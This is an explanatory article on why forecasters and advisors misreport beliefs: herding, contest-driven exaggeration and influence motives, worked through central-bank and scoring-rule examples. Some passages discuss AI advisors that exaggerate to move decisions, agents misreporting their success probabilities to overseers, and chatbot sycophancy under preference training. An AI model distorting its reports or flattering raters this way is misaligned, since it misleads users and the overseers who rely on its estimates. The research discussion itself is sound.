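# When AI advisors exaggerate to move decisions they do not control

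## What does it mean for an advisor to report honestly?

An advisor reports what it knows or expects, and someone else decides what to do about it. Equity analysts, weather services, staff economists and, increasingly, AI systems all do this. Economists have long worried that an advisor may want something besides an accurate report, such as to look well informed, to beat rival forecasters, or to get a particular decision out of the person it advises. Any of these aims can give the advisor a reason to report a number it does not believe. There is a body of theory on when that happens and which way the report moves, and a fair amount of data, mostly from finance and central banking. The same questions now come up for AI systems that advise people or other AI systems.

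The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, is a good first case. Its Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates. According to the Federal Reserve's *Who is on the Federal Open Market Committee?*, up to twelve people vote, including the governors in Washington, the president of the New York Reserve Bank, and four of the other eleven regional presidents, who serve one-year terms in rotation. The seven presidents without a vote still attend and join the discussion. According to the Federal Reserve's guide to the projections, every governor and president, including those without a vote, submits forecasts for growth, unemployment and inflation four times a year. Saphir (2026) reported in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review* that the median forecast in June 2026 put inflation at 3.6% by the end of the year. The new chair, Kevin Warsh, declined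 to submit projections and announced a review of the practice.

Suppose a Federal Reserve Bank president in a non-voting year expects inflation to be one percentage point higher than everyone else expects. She wants higher interest rates but can't vote for them. She can only submit a forecast that her voting colleagues will read. Should she report the one-point difference she expects, or claim two points to push them toward higher rates?

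An AI system can be in her position. A company asks a forecasting model how many weeks late a product will ship. A manager reads the answer and decides whether to hire contractors, or a second AI system reads it and reassigns staff without asking anybody. The model has no authority over either decision, but both depend on its forecast. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies a narrower case, in which an AI agent reports how likely its own proposed action is to succeed and an overseer uses that estimate to decide whether to allow the action. The system's goals may also differ from its user's. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists some everyday examples: recommender systems that optimize for engagement, sales assistants for purchases, and negotiating agents for concessions.

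### Belief, signal and report

To say whether the official's forecast is honest, one needs to know what she believes, and a small model makes that precise. The version here follows Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*. There is an unknown quantity x. Everyone shares some public information about it, which amounts to a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with mean μ and precision v. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a high v means that the public information pins x down tightly. The advisor also sees something nobody else sees, a private signal s, which equals x plus random noise. The signal's precision is τ. Putting the two together by Bayes' rule gives the advisor's belief, its best estimate of x:

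m = (vμ + τs) / (v + τ)

This is a weighted average, and each source of information gets weight in proportion to its precision.

In the official's example, let x be the gap, in percentage points, between actual inflation and the publicly expected rate, so the public estimate is μ = 0. Her contacts with local businesses suggest a gap of s = 2. If the two sources are equally precise, with v = τ = 1, her belief is m = (0 + 2)/2 = 1.

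She sees a 2 but believes a 1 because a signal of 2 can arise either from inflation really heading up or from the businesses she happened to talk to being unusual. With equal precisions, the sensible guess is that each accounts for half of the signal. She would believe 1.5 if the signal were three times as precise (τ = 3), and 0.5 if it were a third as precise.

A report r is honest if it equals the advisor's belief m, so the honest report here is 1. Conformity, which economists also call herding, means reporting something closer to the consensus than one's belief is. The consensus c is the estimate others already hold or have published. In the simplest models c equals μ, so a report of 0.5 would be conformity here. Exaggeration means reporting something more extreme than one's belief in order to win a contest or move a decision. Economists call it anti-herding when the report moves away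 from the consensus, as a report of 1.5 would here. If the official reported her raw signal of 2, she might feel that she was being candid, but anyone who took the 2 as her forecast would be given a number twice as large as the one she expects.

### Paying for accuracy

Suppose that the official's employer pays her by formula once the inflation figure is out, and that she cares about nothing else. An obvious formula charges her the square of her error, (x − r)². She does not know x when she reports, but she can work out the penalty to expect:

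expected penalty = 1/(v + τ) + (r − m)²

The first term is the uncertainty that remains after she has used everything she knows. It is 0.5 in the example, and her report doesn't change it. The second term is the squared distance between her report and her belief, which is zero only when she honestly reports what she believes.

| Report r | What it amounts to | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | repeating the consensus | 1.50 |
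| 0.5 | conformity | 0.75 |
| 1 | honest report | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | exaggeration | 0.75 |
| 2 | passing on the raw signal | 1.50 |

A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives a forecaster her best expected score when she reports what she believes. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general definition for forecasts that are whole probability distributions. Write S(P, Q) for the score a forecaster expects when she announces P but believes Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if every announcement other than Q has a lower expected score. Squared error on a single number is proper but not strictly proper, because it rewards her for reporting the mean of her belief accurately but not for reporting how sure she is of it.

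The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, which applies the same squared error to probabilities. It comes from meteorology. Ziegel notes in *Proper scoring rules* that Brier showed in 1950 that forecasters of yes-or-no events cannot lower their expected penalty by misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 0.7. Her penalty for announcing q is (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it stays dry. Announcing 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Announcing either 0.5 or 0.9 raises it to 0.25, and claiming that rain is certain raises it to 0.30.

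Another rule, which looks as fair as Brier's, pays a forecaster the probability she gave to what happened: q if it rains, 1 − q if it does not. If she believes the chance of rain is 0.70, reporting that belief earns her 0.58 on average, while announcing certain rain earns 0.70. She does best under this rule by claiming certainty whenever she thinks rain more likely than not. The textbook chapter *Scoring Rules* shows that Brier's rule is essentially the same payment with a quadratic penalty, which stops forecasters from exaggerating to 0 or 1. Adjusting a proper rule, one that rewards honest reports, can accidentally make it improper. Meteorologists often restate a score as an improvement over a reference forecast, and Gneiting and Raftery point out that this "skill score" is generally improper even when the original score is proper.

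All of this assumes that the score is the advisor's only stake. Under the squared penalty, shading an honest forecast by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the 0.50 the official expects to lose anyway. Because small lies add so little to the penalty, even a modest second interest in the report will usually shift it a little. This is why proper scores can fail once forecasts change decisions.

### Three reasons to shade a report

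An advisor with a reputation motive wants others to think it well informed, so it tends to shift its report toward the consensus. An advisor with a contest motive wants to be more accurate than its rivals when the best forecaster takes most of the reward, so it tends to report a number farther from the consensus than its belief is. An advisor with an influence motive wants a particular decision, so it shifts its report toward whatever number would bring about that decision.

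Unlike the other two motives, the influence motive can bias forecasts in the same direction every time, which matters for interpreting data. Suppose that in another year the official's signal is −2, so she believes −1. If she were competing for a forecasting prize, she might report 1.5 in the first year and −1.5 in the second, and over a long career her distortions would average out to zero. If she always wants higher interest rates, she might report 1.5 and −0.5, which is half a point too high both times. Someone who saw only the second forecast would take her for a conformist, because it is closer to the consensus than her belief is.

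### Being wrong is not the same as being dishonest

A report's error is r − x, the gap between the report and what happens, and its distortion is r − m, the gap between the report and what the advisor believes. The official who honestly reports 1 will still miss by more than 0.7 points about one time in three, because her information leaves that much uncertainty. If she reports 2 and inflation does overshoot by two points, her error is zero by luck, but she has still distorted her forecast by one point.

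Researchers who study real forecasts cannot observe forecasters' beliefs. For example, four advisors could all see a signal of 2, face a public estimate of 0 with precision 1, and report 1.5.

| Advisor | Belief | Report | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a signal of precision 3 and knows it | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Has a signal of precision 1 but takes it for 3 (overconfidence) | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes, though mistaken |
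| Has a signal of precision 1 but starts from its own prior estimate of 1 (disagreement) | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Has a signal of precision 1 and wants to stand out or to move a decision | 1 | 1.5 | No |

A long record will eventually show which advisor has the better signal, because that advisor's departures from the consensus will turn out to be about the right size. It is much less useful for distinguishing exaggeration, overconfidence and differing priors. Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that overconfidence would produce the same pattern they interpret as exaggeration, and that differing priors could make their estimate of exaggeration too high.

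The Federal Reserve asks each official to forecast inflation assuming that interest rates follow the path that official thinks appropriate. Two officials with identical views of the economy can therefore report honestly and still submit different inflation forecasts, because one assumes higher rates.

A better test is to change what the advisor stands to gain while leaving its information alone. If the report changes, the payoff is the likely reason. The rotation of votes among Reserve Bank presidents comes close to this, and economists have used it to look for exaggeration by officials without a vote. Raphael Bostic, then president of the Atlanta Reserve Bank, had a vote one year in three, and in the Atlanta Fed's *Getting Out the Vote* (2021) he described his preparation as the same either way: "We still have the same opportunities to speak and participate." Experimenters can go further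 with AI systems. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tell a language model the true value of x before it advises, so it is clear what an honest report would be.

Here, a distortion is "strategic" if an advisor's report differs from its belief because of the payoff, and would match that belief if the payoff changed. The definition doesn't require anyone to have planned the distortion, so it can apply to software.

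The word "calibrated" causes similar confusion. In statistics, a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she announces a 70% chance of rain. Lovén and Tarkoma use the word for a report that equals the reporter's own probability, which is what we call honesty here. An AI system can be honest but statistically miscalibrated if it sincerely reports inaccurate probabilities. Conversely, a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day will pass the statistical test even though she withholds everything she knows about the next day's weather.

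### Cheap talk and equilibrium

A Brier score penalizes misreporting, but much advice carries no such penalty. Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it carries no penalty and the recipient cannot check it on arrival. A shop's chatbot that recommends the more expensive model is engaged in cheap talk, and an official who forecasts next year's inflation is doing nearly the same. Cheap talk can still work well when the chatbot's goal matches the customer's.

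Advice can be cheap talk even when the truth comes out later. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's (2006) model of reputational cheap talk, an expert faces no direct penalty for any message and cares only about how an evaluator responds to it. The evaluator may later compare the forecast with the outcome, but the outcome hurts the expert only through what the evaluator then concludes about her.

The decision-maker interprets a report according to how she expects the advisor to behave, and the advisor chooses its report with those expectations in mind. In an equilibrium, each party correctly expects what the others will do and does the best it can in response. Honesty is an equilibrium if the advisor would still report what it believes when it knows that the decision-maker takes every report at face value. Her trust is then justified, and nobody has a reason to change. If the advisor would misreport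 instead, a sensible decision-maker will start to discount its reports and the advisor will allow for the discount, so any equilibrium must involve a different way of reporting and interpreting reports.

Distorted reports can still inform someone who knows how they are distorted. Suppose the official always reports three-quarters of her signal, when an honest report would be half of it. If she sees a signal of 2, she reports 1.5. A colleague who knows her habit loses no information, because he can divide 1.5 by 0.75 to recover the signal, then halve it to work out that she believes 1. A newcomer who takes the 1.5 literally will set interest rates for an inflation problem 50% larger than the official expects.

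An advisor whose only stake is its Brier score passes the face-value test, because honest reporting gives it the best expected score whatever anyone else thinks. Marinovic and colleagues find that a forecaster who cares only about her reputation for accuracy fails the same test.

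## When does a reputation for accuracy push an advisor toward the consensus?

Wanting to look accurate can, oddly, lead an advisor to report inaccurately. Suppose the Federal Reserve official no longer cares about interest rates and wants only to look well informed to her colleagues. As before, the public estimate is 0, she has seen a signal of 2, and her own estimate is 1. Her colleagues will check her forecast against the inflation figure when it comes out. Reporting 1 seems the obvious choice, since she expects it to be closest to the truth.

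Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, explain why she would do better to report a different number. Her colleagues use her forecast to judge how good her sources are. In the model, nobody knows how talented she is, including her, but a talented advisor's signals tend to be close to the outcome. So her colleagues infer her signal from her report and compare it with actual inflation.

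If her colleagues expect honesty, they double whatever she reports to recover her signal, because an honest report is half the signal. They infer from a report of 1 that she saw a 2. But she expects inflation to overshoot by only 1, so she expects her signal to turn out a point too high, and an honest report would reveal that error. She would look better if her colleagues thought she had seen a 1, so she reports 0.5.

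| Report | Signal her colleagues infer | Expected squared gap between that signal and the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 (honest) | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |

Her best report is still 0.5 if we replace the squared gap with any other evaluation that depends only on the size of the gap and gets worse as the gap grows. She would do exactly as well by repeating the consensus as by being honest.

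How far she shades depends on how much she trusts her signal. Let k = τ/(v + τ) be the weight that her belief puts on the signal. Then

reputation-seeking report = μ + k²(s − μ)

An honest report would have k in place of k².

The advisor reports only a fraction k of the difference between her honest estimate and the consensus. Here k is one half. If her signal were three times as precise as the public information, k would be three quarters, and her honest estimate would be 1.5, but she would report about 1.13.

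The incentive vanishes as k approaches 1, which happens when her signal is close to perfect or when there is little or no public information to set against it. With no public estimate, a signal of 2 leads to a belief of 2, so she has no expected error to hide. In the more general *Reputational cheap talk* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen find one more exception, which is a source that is either exactly right or pure noise. An advisor with such a source should report her signal unchanged, because any other number has no chance of being exactly right. They prove that, outside special cases like these, full honesty fails for almost any prior beliefs and almost any way of valuing a reputation.

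Her colleagues could get her to honestly forecast 1 by committing in advance to judge her only on the gap between forecast and outcome. But they would then have to ignore what the forecast reveals about her signal, which is what they want to know.

### When the audience expects shading

Her colleagues may realize that she reports a quarter of her signal and start multiplying her reports by four. They then infer from her report of 0.5 that she saw a 2, which she wanted to avoid, so she would like to cut her report to 0.25. They can adjust again, and so can she. No precise code can last, because whatever she has seen, she would like her colleagues to infer something less extreme.

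Vague messages can still convey information in equilibrium. In the simplest case, the official reports only whether her signal was above the public estimate ("high") or below it ("low"). If her signal was above the estimate, she expects the outcome to be above it too, which would improve her reputation if she had said "high", so she gains nothing by saying "low".

Colleagues who hear "high" should estimate the inflation gap at about 0.56, whether her signal was 2 or 0.1. That estimate is right on average, so the shading is gone, but the one-word report also loses a good deal of information. Without any report, the variance of the colleagues' beliefs about the gap is 1. An honest number would cut it to 0.50, and the one-word report cuts it to 0.68, which is nearly two thirds of the possible improvement. The loss falls mainly on strong signals. An official who sees a signal of 3 estimates the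 gap at 1.5, but her colleagues still estimate it at 0.56. In another equilibrium, she says the same thing every time and everyone sensibly ignores her.

On average, the official gains nothing from any of this, at least if she values reputation in proportion to how talented people think she is. However she reports, a rational audience's average opinion of her talent must equal the opinion it started with.

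This prediction is hard to test. The forecasts are unbiased, so a researcher looking for shading would find none, and showing that information had been lost would require access to what the forecaster privately knew. Real forecasters also publish numbers with decimal places. The incentive to shade probably matters most where the equilibrium breaks down. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that shading toward the consensus can persist if the audience is not fully rational, or if the forecaster cares about accuracy as well as reputation.

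The pull toward the consensus can reverse if an advisor knows more about her own talent than her audience does, as she may before long in a real career. Advisors with better signals hold beliefs that differ more from the public estimate, so an advisor who knows she is good may exaggerate the difference to show her ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that concern for reputation makes forecasters conservative when they don't know their ability, and makes them exaggerate when they know it well enough. But the exaggeration result holds only if the audience expects forecasters to report their beliefs. If the audience expects raw signals, advisors who know their ability still shade toward the public estimate, though the able ones do so less.

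### Copying a colleague, pleasing a boss

Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers worried about their reputation in the labor market may mimic other managers' investments and ignore what they privately know. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either smart or dumb, and neither knows which they are. Smart managers tend to see the same evidence, including the same misleading evidence, while dumb managers see noise.

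Suppose the first manager invests and the second has a bad signal. If the second declines, the market learns that the two disagreed. Smart managers seldom disagree, so both look worse. If the second also invests and the project fails, the market may conclude that anybody with the same evidence would have made the mistake. Smirnov and Starkov (2026), in *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, describe this as preferring to share the blame rather than be wrong alone.

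In a comment on Scharfstein and Stein's paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that managers can herd even if smart managers' signals are uncorrelated. Scharfstein and Stein had thought the correlation was essential. Suppose that each manager's signal is right 65% of the time, independently of the other's, and that the investment starts with a 55% chance of success. The first manager sees a good signal and invests, which raises the chance to 69%. The second manager then sees a bad signal, which cancels the first and brings the chance back to 55%. Investing is still more likely to look right than declining, so he invests. If a failure would cost $3 million and a success would earn $2 million, his employer would have wanted him to decline.

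He would be torn only if the chance had started at exactly 50%. Scharfstein and Stein assumed 50% in this symmetric case, which is why they needed correlated signals to make him copy. Correlation strengthens the pull to copy, but a public estimate that leans one way is enough to create it. The official in the running example shades her forecast even though there is no other forecaster.

Copying can also be hard to recognize from outside, and a decline in forecast quality over time is only weak evidence of it. Studies of company earnings forecasts have repeatedly found that early forecasts are more informative than late ones, and a common explanation is that latecomers copy earlier forecasters. Smirnov and Starkov get the same pattern in a model with a single analyst who has nobody to copy. The analyst knows whether he is an expert, who may discover the answer at any time, or a quack, who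 never will. If late predictions earned more credit, experts would delay reporting what they knew, so in equilibrium a correct early prediction must earn more. Any prediction lowers the analyst's reputation until the outcome is known, while silence gradually improves it. Quacks therefore make predictions only if the very top reputations bring disproportionately large rewards.

An advisor may also conform to the person who evaluates her, as in Canice Prendergast's 1993 model of "yes men". The evaluator compares the advisor's report with his own private information, which the advisor can partly guess. Suppose the official believes 1 but has picked up hints that the chair's reading is 3. She would then report something above 1, which is further from the public consensus of 0. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that this is essentially the opposite of the shading in their model, because the report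 is judged against the evaluator's opinion instead of the outcome. In both models, advisors cannot convey all their information. But a yes man's reports will look bold to anyone who compares them with the consensus and doesn't know what the evaluator thinks.

### A test with colored balls

In a laboratory, researchers can control what an advisor knows. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) had 94 participants play 64 rounds of a reputational cheap talk game, some as reporters and others as evaluators. The game used balls with a colored shell around a hidden core. The reporter's signal was the color of the shell, and the outcome to predict was the color of the core. Each ball was equally likely to come from an informative urn, where every shell matched its core, or an uninformative urn, where the shell gave no clue to the core. Neither player knew which urn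 a ball came from.

The reporter told the evaluator the color of the shell. If the shell was blue, she had to report blue, but if it was orange, she could either tell the truth or claim it was blue. The evaluator then saw the core and estimated the probability that the ball had come from the informative urn. The reporter earned more when the estimate was higher, while the evaluator was paid for accuracy.

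Meloso and colleagues varied how predictable the outcome was. In some rounds six cores in ten were blue, and in others eight in ten. When six in ten are blue, a core with an orange shell is orange two times in three, so a reporter whose evaluator trusts her should tell the truth. When eight in ten are blue, a core with an orange shell is still blue 57% of the time. A reporter who sees an orange shell then does better by claiming blue, whatever the evaluator believes, so honesty can't be an equilibrium.

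Once they had some experience, reporters planned to tell the truth 49% of the time when the outcome was less predictable and 37% when it was more predictable. The difference is statistically significant and in the direction the theory predicts, but it is modest, given that the theory allows complete honesty in one condition and none in the other. About 41% of reporters misreported most of the time in both conditions, 30% mostly told the truth in both, and only 15% switched from truth to misreporting, as the theory allows.

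Two results were not what standard theory predicts. One is that, with eight blue cores in ten, more than a third of plans were truthful even though claiming blue would have raised a reporter's expected rating by about 10 points out of 100. Meloso and colleagues suggest that some people dislike lying. They stressed this honesty in an earlier version of the paper, but in the 2022 version they put more emphasis on how common misreporting was even where honesty could have been sustained.

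The evaluators also behaved surprisingly, judging errors more harshly in the condition where errors were less informative. When reporters often claim blue regardless of what they saw, a wrong "blue" reveals less about the urn, so evaluators should hold it against the reporter less. Given how reporters actually behaved, the right estimate after a wrong "blue" was 40% with six blue cores and 44% with eight, but evaluators' estimates averaged 35% and 30%. Their behavior fits a learning model in which people mistake accuracy for truthfulness. The mistake was useful in one way, because harsher treatment of wrong reports made misreporting less profitable.

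Trust mattered a good deal. When 47 new participants reported to a computer program that treated every report as true, the share of truthful plans with six blue cores rose by 17 percentage points, to about two thirds, while the share with eight did not change noticeably. Participants behaved the same way with a program that started with no assumption about their honesty and learned from experience as they did with human evaluators.

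The experiment used only two colors, so it cannot show whether people adjust a number by degrees. But it does support the basic mechanism, in which reporters suppress unexpected information more often when the public estimate is more certain.

### Cautious stars and selective audiences

Advice often comes down to a choice between a safe option and a risky one, and here reputation can work differently. In Lukyanov and Vlasova's *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025), the decision-maker always follows safe advice, and follows risky advice more often when the expert has a high reputation. Only a risky project that goes ahead can succeed or fail in public. Let G be what the expert's reputation gains from a success, L what it loses from a failure, and b any bonus she gets for success. She recommends the risky option when her probability of success is at least

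L / (G + L + b)

A junior expert who gains 1 from success and loses 1 from failure needs a 50% chance of success to break even. A star who gains 0.5 and loses 1.5 needs a 75% chance. A bonus of 1 for success would bring the star's threshold back to 50%.

The conclusion that stars play it safe depends on the assumption that reputational losses grow relative to gains as reputation rises. This is plausible, because people expect a star to succeed and are more surprised when she fails, but Lukyanov and Vlasova give an example in which the assumption does not hold and stars take more risks. They also suggest that stars are cautious because people follow their advice more often. However, the chance of the advice being followed cancels out in their formula, so the conclusion depends entirely on the assumption about gains and losses. "Conservative" here means favoring the safe option, which may not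 be the consensus. If everyone else is enthusiastic about a risky drug trial, a cautious star would go against the consensus.

All the models so far reward the advisor according to what the audience believes about her. Often, though, the audience has to choose an advisor, such as a consultant to hire or a news source to follow. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) finds that this can remove the incentive to conform. In its model, a judge hears two speakers, each of whom wants only to be chosen. One is an expert who knows the answer, a number between −1 and 1, and the other is a quack who knows nothing. The judge has her own rough idea of the answer, which lets her rule out numbers too far from it.

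If only one answer is plausible to the judge, she correctly picks the speaker who gave it. If both are plausible and the expert is telling the truth, she can't tell the speakers apart. Suppose she then tosses a coin. The quack will want to give the answer most likely to pass her plausibility check, which is a moderate one, so the familiar pull toward the expected answer returns. When the judge's own information can be off by up to two thirds, an answer of 0 from the quack passes about 63% of the time and an answer of 1 only 33%.

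Now suppose the judge breaks ties in favor of the more extreme answer, by just enough to make up for its lower chance of passing. With the same rough information, an answer of 1 wins a tie 78% of the time. The quack then has no reason to prefer moderate answers, and the expert does best by telling the truth. The judge identifies the expert about 74% of the time, and Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other way of organizing the debate does better.

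Hörner and Onuchic's main application is to AI chatbots, which developers commonly train by having people choose between two answers to the same question. The expert is a chatbot with access to the relevant data, and the quack is one without it. AI researchers use the term sycophancy for giving people the answer they already expect. The uninformed chatbot gains from doing this if raters choose at random between equally plausible answers, but not if they lean toward the less expected one.

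The result requires the judge to break ties in a particular way when both answers are plausible, but she is indifferent in those cases, so her payoff gives her no reason to do so. The game also has other equilibria, including one in which she learns nothing. The model assumes that exactly one speaker is the expert, although truth-telling survives when the expert's knowledge is imperfect and the quack has a noisier version of it. Actual raters may well break ties the wrong way. Hörner and Onuchic cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human preference data favors answers that match what users already believe.

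## When does it pay an advisor to stand apart from the consensus?

Newspapers and companies often reward only the most accurate forecaster. Ottaviani and Sørensen mention the *Wall Street Journal*'s twice-yearly survey, which typically gave the winner a write-up. They suggest that the public remembers who came first more easily than how large each forecaster's error was.

Suppose the Federal Reserve official enters a contest like this. As before, the public estimate is 0, she has seen a signal of 2, and she believes 1. She has a great many rivals, each with a private signal as precise as hers, and whoever comes closest to actual inflation shares the prize. With so many entries, some will be exactly right whatever happens. She therefore wins only if inflation lands on her number, and she splits the prize with everyone else who chose it. Her expected prize is proportional to

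q(f | s) / γ(f | f)

Here q(f | s) is how likely she thinks inflation is to equal her forecast f, and γ(f | f) is the density of rivals at f if inflation equals f.

Her chance of being right is highest at her honest forecast of 1. Near the top of a bell curve the slope is almost flat, so a small move costs her very little. The number of rivals who are right, however, falls steadily as inflation gets further from 0, because honest forecasters all lean toward the public estimate. If her rivals are honest, the trade-off looks like this, with every figure relative to the honest report:

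| Report | Chance of being right | Rivals sharing the prize | Expected prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 1.45 | 0.54 |
| 1 (honest) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

Raising her report from 1 to 1.1 lowers her chance of winning by 1% and cuts the number of people she would share a win with by 10%. She does best by reporting her raw signal of 2, twice what she believes.

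The official's rivals can also work out that exaggerating pays. Once they exaggerate too, they bunch less tightly around the consensus, and she gains less by moving away from it. Ottaviani and Sørensen find a single symmetric equilibrium of this kind, in which everyone puts a weight of [√(τ² + 4vτ) − τ]/(2v) on their private signal. With equal precisions, the weight is 0.618 instead of the honest 0.5, and the official reports about 1.24.

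The advisor exaggerates even when everyone expects it, because the contest rewards the number she reports, regardless of what readers infer from it. Readers who know her rule for exaggerating can still recover her signal.

The exaggeration is proportionally worst when forecasters know least. If private signals are a hundredth as precise as the public information, honest forecasters would put a weight of about 1% on them, and their forecasts in any one year would have a standard deviation of 0.1. In the contest, the weight is nearly 10% and the standard deviation is 0.95, almost as large as the public's uncertainty about inflation. Someone who took this disagreement as a sign that forecasters knew a lot would be badly wrong. If signals are nine times as precise as the public information, the contest hardly changes the weight, raising it from 90% to 91%. With no public estimate, rivals have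 nothing to cluster around, so forecasters have no incentive to exaggerate.

In smaller contests, a forecaster can do better by moving slightly away from the consensus than by going to an extreme. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with three forecasters and an outcome that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three honestly report 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If one of them shifts to just below 0.5, that forecaster wins almost half the time, but one who shifts to 0 wins only a quarter of the time.

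### When a prize and a reputation pull in opposite directions

Most forecasters presumably care about their reputation as well as about winning, and a concern for reputation pulls them toward the consensus. Marinovic and colleagues put both motives into one payoff, multiplying the reputation payoff raised to the power δ by the contest payoff raised to the power 1 − δ. The ratio θ = δ/(1 − δ) measures the strength of reputation relative to competition. In equilibrium the forecaster reports

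f = (1 − α)μ + αs

α = [√(τ² + 4vτ − 8θv²/(τ + v)) − τ] / (2v)

When τ = v = 1, the weight on the signal simplifies to α = [√(5 − 4θ) − 1]/2.

| θ | Weight on the signal (α) | Report after a signal of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure contest) | 0.618 | 1.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.500 | 1.00 (honest) |
| 0.5 | 0.366 | 0.73 |
| 0.75 | 0.207 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

At θ = 1 the forecast repeats the public estimate. Just below that point, a reader who knew the model perfectly could in principle still recover the signal, but only if the forecast were reported very precisely. At θ = 0.99, a signal of 2 produces a report of 0.02, which becomes 0 when rounded to the nearest tenth. For θ of 1 or more, no equilibrium of this form conveys any information, and forecasters can at best send coarse messages like the "high" and "low" of the pure reputation model.

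Honesty requires θ to equal τv/[2(τ + v)], which Marinovic and colleagues call a knife-edge case. An employer would have trouble keeping θ there, because the right value depends on how good the forecasters' information is. Suppose an employer sets θ at 0.25, which is correct when τ = v = 1. If the next question is harder and everyone's signal is half as precise, forecasters give their signals a weight of 0.23 instead of the honest 0.33. If signals are a third as precise, the informative equilibrium disappears. If they are three times as precise, forecasters exaggerate slightly.

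This balance also makes a forecaster's record harder to interpret. If her reports match her beliefs, she may care about neither prizes nor reputation, or she may care about both in proportions that cancel out. In the second case, a change in either interest, such as a new award or a promotion, would make her reports dishonest. When Marinovic and colleagues fitted the model to published forecasts of American economic growth, they found that competition was a much stronger influence than reputation.

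### Boldness as proof of ability

An advisor who knows her own ability may exaggerate to show it, even when there is no prize. Marinovic and colleagues credit Trueman (1994) with noticing that more extreme predictions indicate more precise information. Suppose some officials have signals three times as precise as the public information and others have signals a third as precise. If they all report honestly, the well-informed officials will be more than 1.5 points from the consensus about 8% of the time, and the poorly informed ones about 0.3% of the time. Colleagues who hear such a bold forecast should think better of whoever made it, at least until the inflation figure comes out. This gives poorly informed officials a reason to sound bold, so well-informed ones have to go further to stand out.

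Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, study a manager who makes a series of investment decisions on one project. The market judges him by his decisions, without seeing how the project turns out. At first he exaggerates what he privately knows, in order to look like a fast learner. Later he becomes too conservative and changes his investments too little when new information arrives, since a large change would suggest that his earlier decisions were poorly informed. Ottaviani and Sørensen expect the opposite of forecasters, who grow bolder over their careers as they learn how able they are. The two predictions are compatible because Prendergast and Stole's manager keeps revisiting the same question and has past decisions to defend.

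If the audience does check the outcome, a bold forecaster risks an embarrassing miss, so forecasters again have a reason to stay near the consensus. According to Marinovic and colleagues, whether this reason outweighs the incentive to exaggerate depends on how much the public already knows. When public information is strong, boldness is a good sign of ability, because only someone with an unusually good source should depart far from that information. If public information is ten times as precise as in the running example, the honest forecasts of well-informed officials spread 2.7 times as widely as those of poorly informed ones. If it is a hundredth as precise as in the example, the difference in spread is about 1%. Everybody then relies almost entirely on a private signal, so distance from the consensus is a weak sign of ability, and the net bias is toward the consensus.

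Rivalry can produce contrarian advice in another way. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, a second manager copies the first to look smart, because smart managers tend to agree. *Herding and anti-herding* (Effinger and Polborn, 2001) changes one assumption, making an expert most valuable when she is the only smart one. For example, a brilliant consultant can charge more when she has no equally brilliant rival who may undercut her. If being the only smart expert is worth enough, the second expert contradicts the first.

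Levy (2004), in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, finds that decision-makers who want to look able for the sake of their careers contradict public information and other people's recommendations too often. This makes sense if following good advice earns them little credit for their own judgment. Some prefer not to consult advisors at all, even when advice is free. Advisors who care only about getting a good outcome then bias their recommendations, so an advisor with no career concerns of its own may still distort its advice because the decision-maker wants to look able.

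### Do more questions make contests honest?

Forecasting tournaments usually ask for probabilities on many questions, score each answer with a proper rule such as Brier's, and give the prize to the forecaster with the best total. A proper rule rewards honesty only if forecasters want to maximize their expected score, but contestants want to outscore everyone else.

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes a single-question contest that the best forecaster cannot win with an honest forecast. An event has a true probability of 0.5. Alice says 0.5, Bob says 0.9 and Charlie says 0.1. Alice is by far the best forecaster, but Bob beats her if the event happens and Charlie beats her if it does not. She could win half the time by claiming certainty in either direction.

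Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, analyze two forecasters who care both about their own score and about beating the other. They find that these forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe, and that a decision-maker who understands this can correct the reports. Contestants do behave this way. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. He built one model of the games and another of what his competitors would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

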